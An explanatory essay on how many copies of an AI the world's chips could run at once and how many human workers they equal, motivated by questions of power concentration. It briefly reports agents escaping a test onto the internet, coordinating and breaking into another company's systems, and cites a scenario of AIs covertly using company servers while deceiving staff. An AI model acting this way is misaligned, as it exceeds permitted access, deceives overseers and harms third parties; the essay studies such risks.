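# How many copies of an AI could run at once, and whether the need for computing power makes AI depend on those who own it

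## Why does the number of running copies matter, and what does each copy need?

Artificial intelligence systems are software, so whoever holds one can copy it for almost nothing. Running the copies costs more, because each one needs time on specialised chips, room in the chips' memory, and electricity. Hardware therefore limits how many copies of an AI can work at once. Several research groups are trying to estimate this limit and how many human workers the running copies would be equivalent to. Both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs are usually called compute.

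The number of running copies matters partly for economic reasons. The research group Epoch AI points out in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that a company can double its stock of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully stand in for human workers, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they ever have.

The number of copies also matters for how power is shared. No one can collect a country's taxes, guard its borders and keep its power stations running alone. Even a dictator needs many other people to do this work, and those people can refuse, bargain or leave. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, argues that this need spreads power through society, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need a broad workforce.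 AI workers loyal to a single person would remove that need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that automating key state functions could reduce the "human buy-in" that a seizure of power requires.

There might also be no person in charge. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that coordinate against humanity, and he deliberately gives them no more than human ability. They are dangerous in this scenario because there are so many of them. A population of skilled workers as large as the human one, able to earn money and do research, would threaten civilisation even if none of them were geniuses.

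In both versions of the argument, whatever replaces a workforce has to be about as large as that workforce. One running copy of an AI as capable as the best human strategist would give a would-be ruler an excellent adviser, but the ruler would still need an army. A million running copies could do the work of a large workforce, but they would need a great deal of hardware. Somebody has to own, power and repair that hardware, so the ruler may end up depending on those people instead.

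Running more copies helps with some kinds of work more than others. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more AIs working in parallel mainly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where use of AI text per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. However, many observers credit a swarm of about 10,000 AIs with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics. This one success doesn't show how well 1,000 would have done. Still, the number of copies may matter less for scientific breakthroughs than it seems. Naam's objection has less force against the argument about power, because most of what a state or a large firm needs from its people is separate, ordinary jobs, such as checking tax returns, that can be done side by side without getting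 harder.

### What a model is, and what it means to run one

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, stored in a file. The numbers do nothing by themselves. A program turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and predicts what text should come next. The program reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so 2,000 tokens fill roughly three pages.

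Training is the one-off computation that produces the weights. The developer starts with useless weights, runs the model over a vast quantity of text and other tasks, and adjusts the weights a little after each attempt until the predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model to do work, without changing its weights. Karnofsky compares training to what Microsoft spent to develop Windows, and inference to what it costs one person to run Windows at home.

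The gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it widens as models grow. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimates that a model with 100 times as many weights needs about 100 times as much calculation for every token. To benefit from the extra size, it also needs about 100 times as much text to learn from, so training it takes about 10,000 times as much calculation. A developer who has just trained a very large model therefore has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it.

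Computer scientists count the calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). During inference, each weight used requires two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token, and only those weights add to the FLOP count. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP.

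An instance is a single run of a model with its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. If two people ask the same chatbot different questions, two instances are running, and neither can access the other's conversation. People who talk about "copies" of an AI nearly always mean instances. *Counting AGIs* includes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson of 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel. These would not require 3 million stored files, because many instances can share one stored copy of the weights.

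An agent is an instance that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such products, describes them as systems that people can instruct to plan and directly execute complex tasks "with only limited human involvement". Counting agents requires a stricter definition, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. A session left idle all day is not an agent in this sense, so their totals measure capacity for work and cannot be compared directly with a company's count of users or open sessions.

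### Copying the file and running it

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they make a 500-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Storing a second copy takes only another drive and the time to copy the file.

To run the model at a useful speed, though, the operator has to load those 500 gigabytes into high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive memory attached to an AI chip, because the processors reread the weights for each step of output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips with 13.4 terabytes of such memory in total. That is about 186 gigabytes per chip, so the weights alone take up most of the memory on three chips. The rest of the rack's memory is for the instances' working data, and each instance adds its own.

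Barak made this point early, in the same 2022 essay. He wrote that people often assume we can clone AI any number of times because it exists in virtual space, when real systems have a "highly non-trivial physical footprint". The models of that year needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, and he expected later ones to need more. That expectation has held up only in part. Chips now have far more memory, and many instances can share one stored copy, so adding an instance takes much less hardware than adding a stored copy. But each instance still uses some of the rack's computing power and memory, which limits how many a rack can run.

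AI chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI progress, scores chips by multiplying their operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers they work on. The H100 scores about 15,800, and a chip that scores twice as high counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic, but running an agent often depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can move data out of its memory. The forecast therefore uses memory bandwidth when it estimates how many research agents a company could run. A total in H100-equivalents is a fair measure of the size of a company's chip supply, but it only roughly indicates how many agents those chips can run.

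In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is around 700 watts per H100-equivalent. A whole data center needs more power than that for each H100-equivalent. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures. Each H100-equivalent there therefore has about 1.6 kilowatts of power capacity, as much as an electric heater uses, and a capital cost of about $50,000.

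### From chips to instances, and from instances to workers

Nearly every estimate of how many copies could run starts from one division:

number of instances = compute available for inference ÷ compute used per instance

Li and Bye multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run, which is equivalent.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 200,000 chips and keeps half of them for training and experiments, leaving 100,000 for inference. Each chip delivers 100 trillion FLOP/s in practice, well below its advertised speed, so together they deliver 10 million trillion. The company's model uses 200 billion FLOP per token and each instance produces 50 tokens a second, so one instance uses 10 trillion FLOP/s. The company can therefore run a million instances at once (10 million trillion divided by 10 trillion), or ten per chip.

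A million instances are not a million employees. A second step has to turn them into human-equivalent workers, where one such worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person:

human-equivalent workers = number of instances × tokens per instance per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's day of work

At 50 tokens a second, an instance running nonstop produces about 4.3 million tokens a day. If a day's worth of some office job takes the model 2 million tokens, including private reasoning and false starts, each instance does the work of slightly more than two people, and the company has the equivalent of a little over 2 million workers. If the job takes 20 million tokens because the model often makes mistakes and has to start over, the same chips do the work of about 200,000 people. If the model can't do the job at all, the chips replace no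 workers, regardless of how many instances are running.

The company can change the number of instances by changing how fast each one runs, with little effect on the number of workers they amount to. If it slowed every instance to 25 tokens a second, it could run 2 million of them, each doing half as much, and the work done in a day would stay about the same. A figure for "agents" is therefore hard to interpret without the speed at which they run. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing all the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's day. They conclude that a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if an AI of that quality needs about as much compute to run as today's systems.

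Li and Bye instead convert agents to employees by hours worked. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so it counts as roughly four employees. This assumes that an hour of the agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, though Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

### One company, the whole world, or an AI on its own

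The formula gives very different answers depending on whose compute goes into it, and public discussion often runs them together.

The number of copies a single company can run depends on how much hardware it can devote to inference. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them for inference. From this and usage statistics, it estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Developers can also rent chips from other companies, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks what the leading developers use separately from what they own.

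The world total is far larger. Li and Bye calculate that memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 would allow enough chips to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. They assume that every one of those chips runs agents, including some that may not yet be installed in a data center. Their estimate is therefore an upper limit for the world's hardware, and nobody controls all of that hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

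An AI acting for itself owns no chips, and the instances already running are there because a developer or a customer started them. In July 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running on security tests got onto the internet without permission, coordinated over an improvised message board and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had chosen to run all of those agents. To run more copies, an AI would need to rent, buy or steal hardware, or get it by deception, and then keep it. Karnofsky suggests that human allies might rent servers for an AI, or that AIs might use a company's machines for their own ends while making everything look normal to the staff. He calls these scenarios speculative and concedes that the owners' ability to switch off the servers would make them harder for the AIs to carry out. How many instances an AI could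 get in this way depends mostly on computer security, money and how people respond, and the number of chips in the world sets only the upper limit.

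## How many agents can the world's AI chips serve at once?

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could together have kept between 14 million and 570 million instances of a large AI model writing at the same time. The range is wide mainly because an instance with a long document in its context needs far more hardware than one with a short question. Epoch AI, which published the estimate in May 2026, calculated how fast one rack of chips can serve one model, corrected the result using tests on real machines, and multiplied it by the number of racks in the world.

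The model is Kimi K2.6, and the rack is Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72. The rack's processors can perform 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and its memory can send them 576 terabytes a second. In the basic case, each request contains 8,000 tokens of input (about twelve pages), and the model answers with 1,000 tokens. This is a little longer than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

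### Reading the request, then writing the answer

The rack handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all 8,000 input tokens at once, since they are all available from the start. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it will need whenever it writes a later token, and stores them in high-bandwidth memory as the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every token it wrote. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or about 280 megabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens.

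During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the processors have to read the weights and the instance's entire KV cache from memory again.

Epoch AI estimates how long each stage takes with a simple rule:

time = the longer of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

The processors can calculate while the next data are on their way, so whichever activity is slower sets the pace.

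Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights for any one token, which takes 64 billion FLOP. An input of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 500 trillion FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds of the whole rack's time. Attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack also has to read 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but it reads them only once, however many requests it is processing together. If B is the number of instances, prefill requires:

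arithmetic: B milliseconds

moving data: 0.9 + 0.0005 × B milliseconds

The second term, which is very small, is the time it takes to write each instance's KV cache into memory. For 100 instances, the rack takes 100 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and about 1 millisecond to move the data, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

Decode has the opposite problem. To write 1,000 tokens for each of B instances, the rack needs:

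arithmetic: 0.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The 868 milliseconds is the time it takes to read all the weights 1,000 times, once per token. The other term is the time it takes to read each instance's KV cache 1,000 times. Memory bandwidth limits decode. With 100 instances, the processors have 50 milliseconds of work, but the memory takes about 920 milliseconds to deliver the data, so the processors sit idle about 95% of the time.

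In prefill, the processors can apply each weight they fetch to many tokens from every input, while in decode they can apply it to at most one token per instance. Kimi K2.6 is already designed to save bandwidth during decode by storing its keys and values in compressed form, which greatly reduces the data it has to read but makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic.

### Why one stored copy serves hundreds of instances

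Reading the weights takes as long for 800 instances as for 100, so operators serve many instances together. The number they serve together is the batch size. They also give the idle processors something to do during decode, by having them start on the prefill of the next requests. Engineers call this chunked prefill. When the two stages overlap in this way, the time for a whole batch depends on the total arithmetic and the total data movement:

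time per batch = the longer of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 instances. Below that number, the rack is waiting for its memory, and another instance costs very little. Above it, the processors are fully busy, and another instance only takes time away from the others. The formula gives these results for batches of different sizes:

| Instances served together | Time for each to receive 1,000 tokens | Tokens per second, each instance | Tokens per second, whole rack |
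|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 35 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 instances to 870 multiplies the rack's total output by six and slows each instance by only 30%. Beyond 870, total output stays the same, so adding instances slows each one in proportion. Running more, slower instances therefore leaves total output unchanged only when the batches are already large. A company that wants very fast instances has to use small batches, which reduces total output.

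Speculative decoding also uses idle processors. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass and keeps the ones that match its own. This roughly triples decode speed at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. Because it saves only memory reads, it stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

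### What real machines achieve

These figures assume that every part of the rack always runs at its advertised speed. On that assumption, and with speculative decoding and some finer details included, Epoch AI calculates that the rack would produce a little over 600,000 tokens a second. To find out how far real machines fall short, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 timed runs of Kimi K2.5, a model that appears to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of tests run by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry.

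On average, the predictions were five times too optimistic. The researchers then adjusted three numbers to fit the formulas to the tests. In the fitted formulas, processors reach 65% of their advertised speed, memory reaches 30%, and each step of output takes an extra 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling. These corrections bring the rack down to about 400,000 tokens a second. The loss is much smaller than fivefold because a rack with a large batch is limited mostly by arithmetic, which the corrections slow less than memory.

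The 400,000 figure is still partly an extrapolation. The largest tests of these models used far fewer chips than the 72 in a full rack, and coordinating that many could create delays that a smaller test wouldn't reveal. But the uncorrected formulas were most accurate in the tests with the highest output, which most resemble a busy rack.

### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

How many instances this supports depends on how fast each one runs. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, including the time spent waiting for the model to read their input. That is about 26 words a second, close to the speed of several leading models in spring 2026. Dividing 400,000 by 35 gives about 11,000 instances on one rack, or nearly 160 per chip.

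At 20 tokens a second, the same rack could serve 20,000 instances. At 200 tokens a second it could serve 2,000 at most, and probably fewer, because the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

An agent that works overnight with nobody waiting could run much more slowly than 35 tokens a second, so the rack could serve even more agents at once. Its memory would eventually run out. After loading the weights, the rack has 12.9 terabytes left, enough for the KV caches of a little over 40,000 instances with contexts of this length. With that many running, each would write fewer than 10 tokens a second.

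### What long contexts do to the count

Coding and research agents work with texts much longer than 8,000 tokens, which need more memory and more computation. The KV cache grows in proportion to the text, reaching about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Attention computation grows faster, because every token is compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples this part of the work. At 25,000 tokens of input, a batch of 130 instances is enough to keep the processors fully busy, compared with 870 at 8,000 tokens.

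By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, which has about half as much again of both arithmetic speed and memory. Both belong to a generation of chips called Blackwell. Epoch AI gives the output of all these racks in tokens per second for three lengths of input, each with a 1,000-token answer. It does not convert them into numbers of instances, but dividing by 35 tokens a second, and then by the 48,000 racks, gives the last two columns here:

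| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell racks | Continuous streams at 35 tokens per second | Average per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of instances by a factor of 40.

The totals count only Blackwell racks, which held about 40% of the computing power of the world's AI chips at that time. Including the other chips would raise the totals, though many are older and serve agents much less efficiently. But the totals also assume that every rack serves Kimi K2.6 around the clock, with nothing set aside for training or experiments, which overstates the number of agents.

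Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the best models of its time. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi's developer, Moonshot, charged for K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot charged little more than its costs. If so, a GPT-5.5 token cost nearly four times as much to produce as a K2.6 token, and the same racks could have run about a quarter as many instances of GPT-5.5.

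For agents, the most doubtful assumption is that every request starts from nothing. In the longest case, the rack reads 128,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 before starting on a different text, so nearly all its computation goes into prefill, the processing of input. About 300 instances keep the processors fully busy, although the memory of a GB200 rack could hold the caches of nearly 3,000. A person who uploads a different book with every question would create this kind of load, but an agent doesn't usually send an entirely new text with each request.

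### Agents that keep their place

A coding agent opens a file, changes a few lines, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. It may do this hundreds of times in one session. Each step adds a little text to a long context the model has already processed, so only the new text needs prefill if the operator keeps the KV cache.

In *AgentX* (2026), Quilici, Shan and Ibarra built a benchmark around this pattern. They and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then replayed the sessions on different chips with the same timing and text lengths. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published recordings preserve only the structure of the work and contain no prompts or code. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with about 1.6 trillion weights, the median request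 had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 tokens of output. Across the benchmark, the cache could supply more than 95% of the input.

A typical request therefore contained fewer than 4,500 new tokens, which is less reading than in Epoch AI's shortest case. But the full cache of 88,000 tokens has to stay in memory, and the processors have to read all of it for every token they write. With Kimi K2.6, that cache would take up about 3.1 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack would have room for about 4,200 agents. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit, because at the 30% of advertised speed that real machines achieved, only about 1,500 agents could write at once at 35 tokens a second, although speculative decoding would raise that number. The others could be waiting for a test to finish or a web page to load, which agents do often.

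At 1,500 to 4,200 agents per rack, 48,000 racks would serve roughly 70 to 200 million agents. This rough estimate describes working agents better than the 14 million above because it doesn't count the computing power for reading the same text over and over.

The AgentX tests show memory filling up on real machines. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on two eight-chip servers, one with Nvidia's B200 chips and one with the B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 server ran 384 sessions at once and had space for the keys and values of about 43 million tokens, compared with 196 sessions and about 22 million tokens on the B200 server. Both had space for about 112,000 tokens per session. The B300 server had nearly twice the space for sessions with only 50% more memory because the model's weights take up the same amount of room on either server, and all the remaining memory can hold keys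 and values.

When a server's fast memory is full, the server can move some of the cache to ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower, or discard it and process the text again later. With 384 sessions, the B300 server had 91% of the input it needed in fast memory. Even with half as many sessions, the B200 server had only 73% there and fetched nearly 20% from ordinary memory.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how the same limit can leave a chip using little of both its arithmetic speed and its bandwidth while it generates text. The chip has no room in memory for more instances, and the small batch it holds can't keep its processors busy. To capture limits like this, Epoch AI now also rates chips with an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used that index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's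 capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as its raw computing power.

### Agents per megawatt

The 384 sessions on the B300 server come to 48 per chip, but that many users might not be happy with the service. SemiAnalysis plots each machine's results over a range of loads, and some of the highest totals come with long waits before the model starts to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, instead sets a standard of service first and then counts how many agents a machine can support while meeting it.

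*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of how many agents a machine can serve at once. The test replays sessions in which agents were working to fix reported problems in public software projects. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The test sets three standards for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under the lowest, three quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must start to receive an answer within 10 seconds. The higher standards require 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits. The testers double the number of agents until the machine misses a target, then try numbers between the last success and the first failure to find the most it can sustain.

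The result is reported mainly as agents per megawatt, because many data centers now find electricity harder to obtain than money. Nvidia says its GB300 rack supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 system. Nvidia has an interest in that comparison, and its engineers tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Still, even if better tuning tripled the H200's score, the GB300 would lead by a factor of nearly seven. The number of agents the world can run therefore depends heavily on how many of its chips are recent.

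AgentPerf counts only the power that the AI chips draw, and leaves out the other processors, the network and the cooling, so a data center with a one-megawatt connection would support fewer agents than the AgentPerf score suggests.

The AgentX tests allow a rough estimate of how many agents the world's AI chips could run at once. SemiAnalysis runs its benchmark on more than 1,000 chips that use about 2 megawatts, or a little under 2 kilowatts per chip. If a B300 draws about that much, 48 sessions per chip come to roughly 25,000 agents per megawatt. The world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. If they had all been as efficient as the B300, they could have run about 250 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most were less efficient, so the true number was lower, perhaps by a large factor.

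The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as a typical agent. SemiAnalysis's staff are heavy users who keep long sessions open, and their median request was more than three times as long as AgentPerf's average. An agent that answers customers' emails might need less context than either. No single number of agents per chip or per megawatt will be right for all these uses.

### The chips that ship through 2027

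Li and Bye based their estimate on memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. It summarises a longer study by Jason Li, also published in October 2026. The abstract on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the exact range as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, the most capable ones available.

Li starts from memory because chipmakers are short of it. The amount shipped determines how many AI chips they can finish, however many processors they can make. Li converts projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, each with nearly 290 gigabytes, then multiplies by the number of agents per chip. Memory is an especially good starting point for counting agents because it also limits how many long sessions each chip can hold.

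The estimate's weak point is the number of agents per chip. Anyone with the hardware can measure this for open models, and Li uses published benchmarks of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can't run closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on their own hardware. The study also uses the cost of an hour of an agent's work, which probably has to replace direct measurement for closed models. If that cost is based on customer prices, it includes the developer's profit, and the hardware could run more agents than the estimate suggests.

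The number of agents depends mostly on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reproduces Li's comparison of five models on the same supply of chips. Claude Fable 5 has the lowest estimate, 30 to 60 million agents, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest, 1.9 billion. One Claude agent thus uses as much hardware as 30 to 60 DeepSeek agents.

Model size explains only a small part of this gap. Quilici and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, less than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rest could come from a larger KV cache, more calculation per token or faster service, and some may come from how the estimate treats closed models. It is hard to say how much each contributes without measurements from Anthropic's own machines. The 1.9 billion figure is more reliable than the 30 to 60 million because it is based on tests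 that other people can repeat.

Li's range for frontier models tops out at about the 170 million streams that Epoch AI's May figures imply for 25,000-token inputs, even though it covers far more chips, because each agent uses much more of a chip's capacity. In the AgentX run, 48 DeepSeek sessions shared one B300, a chip with about as much memory as a GB300. At that density, 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million chips. If the same 40 million chips can run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, each chip supports about one to four of them.

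An organisation with a million GB300s running at full capacity could run roughly one to four million frontier agents, or nearly 50 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For most purposes, the useful number lies between these and depends on how many of the jobs DeepSeek V4 Pro can do.

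## How much human work would those agents do?

A person's working day has no fixed size in tokens, so expressing AI activity as a number of workers requires choosing a measure, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. Epoch AI considered three measures in the October 2025 article that estimated OpenAI's digital workers at about 7 million. Epoch started from the number of tokens that OpenAI could generate in a day.

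### How many tokens OpenAI could generate

OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. At full speed, one H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so together they could perform about 8 × 10^25 a day (10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 30% of full speed when they run models, which lowers the total to around 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 could generate roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

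Epoch AI also estimated the number from how much people use OpenAI's products. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so by September it was probably handling around 4 billion. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Other companies' software running on OpenAI's models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

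The first result estimates how many tokens the chips could produce and the second how many people requested, so the two could have differed. Epoch AI combined them into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the figure for OpenAI is plausible.

### Three measures of a person's day

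People think far more than they write or speak, so Epoch AI's first measure is the speed of thought, which it puts at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

Nobody knows precisely how fast people think. AI 2027's forecast treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. At that speed, the estimate of 80 million workers falls to 50 million. A bigger problem is that a token from GPT-5 may not be equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need, but that it needs far more for some other work.

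The second measure avoids this problem by starting from finished work. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, knows how long a person takes to do each of a set of software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as finding the fault in a program, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. A person's thinking in that hour comes to about 30,000 tokens, so GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many for the same work. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take GPT-5 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

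Epoch AI combined the two measures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the task-based range and less than a tenth of the thinking-speed result, so it depends mostly on how many tokens GPT-5 uses for software tasks. A day of some other office job could take far more or far fewer tokens.

An older approach compares the chips with a human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match its abilities, given the right software. One of his methods starts with synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect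 of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would be enough for only about 100,000 brains, some 70 times fewer than 7 million. Epoch AI's article gives the difference as 500 times, which doesn't fit these numbers. But its abstract refers to "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 50 million would be 500 times as many as 100,000, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the estimate.

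Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because Epoch AI's other two measures assume an eight-hour day, while each of these 100,000 brains runs around the clock and so works three shifts. Counted in eight-hour days, they amount to about 350,000 workers, 20 times fewer than 7 million.

| Measure | One person's day | OpenAI's workers, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
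| Software tasks of known length | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain computation, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 100,000 |
| Brain computation, 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | about 350,000 |

The brain measure is also very uncertain. If running one brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, the same chips could run about 12 million brains around the clock. If it takes 10^17, they could run only about 1,000.

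The brain estimate also has little to do with how today's models work. With 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-5 could write between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, whereas a person thinks at about 8. Much of the brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and running a body, which GPT-5 doesn't need to do to debug a program. A brain estimate is useful for guessing how much hardware a future AI with every human ability might need, but for a model that already exists, it is better to count the tokens it uses on real tasks.

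### Newer counts, and the trouble with counting tokens

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026), a rougher calculation, estimates that the whole world had only 6.8 million "AI workers" in early 2026. Each works 40 hours a week and writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or nearly 3 million per working day, which is well within the range that Epoch AI derived from software tasks. One of the site's three methods divides the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of such a worker. The total is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, because Epoch AI counted what a single company's chips could do.

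Li and Bye estimate that chips made through 2027 could run enough frontier agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, about one for every person alive.

Counting tokens is one way to check what those hours are worth. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second without a break produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the work of more than 12 people if measured by thinking speed, but only 0.4 to 4 people if measured by software tasks, depending on how many tokens the tasks take. Li and Bye's conversion gives about 4 people, at the high end of the task-based range. That figure would be more reasonable if newer models need fewer tokens per task than GPT-5 did, which they might. But agents also write nothing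 while they wait for web pages and tests, which reduces their daily output.

There may not be enough paid work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues have recently been growing fivefold a year, and even at that rate they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows even faster, prices will fall or many of the agents will go unused.

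Token counts have also become less reliable as agents have replaced people as the main users of AI. On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*), but most of the agents' tokens were text they were rereading.

Counting the tokens an agent rereads can make it look far more productive than it is. If we counted every token in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions as thought, three typical requests would add up to more than a full day of human thinking, but the agent would have written only about two pages. A fair count must either leave out the reread tokens or, as Epoch AI did with the software tasks, use the same kind of token in the numerator and the denominator.

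### Only the tasks that AI can already do

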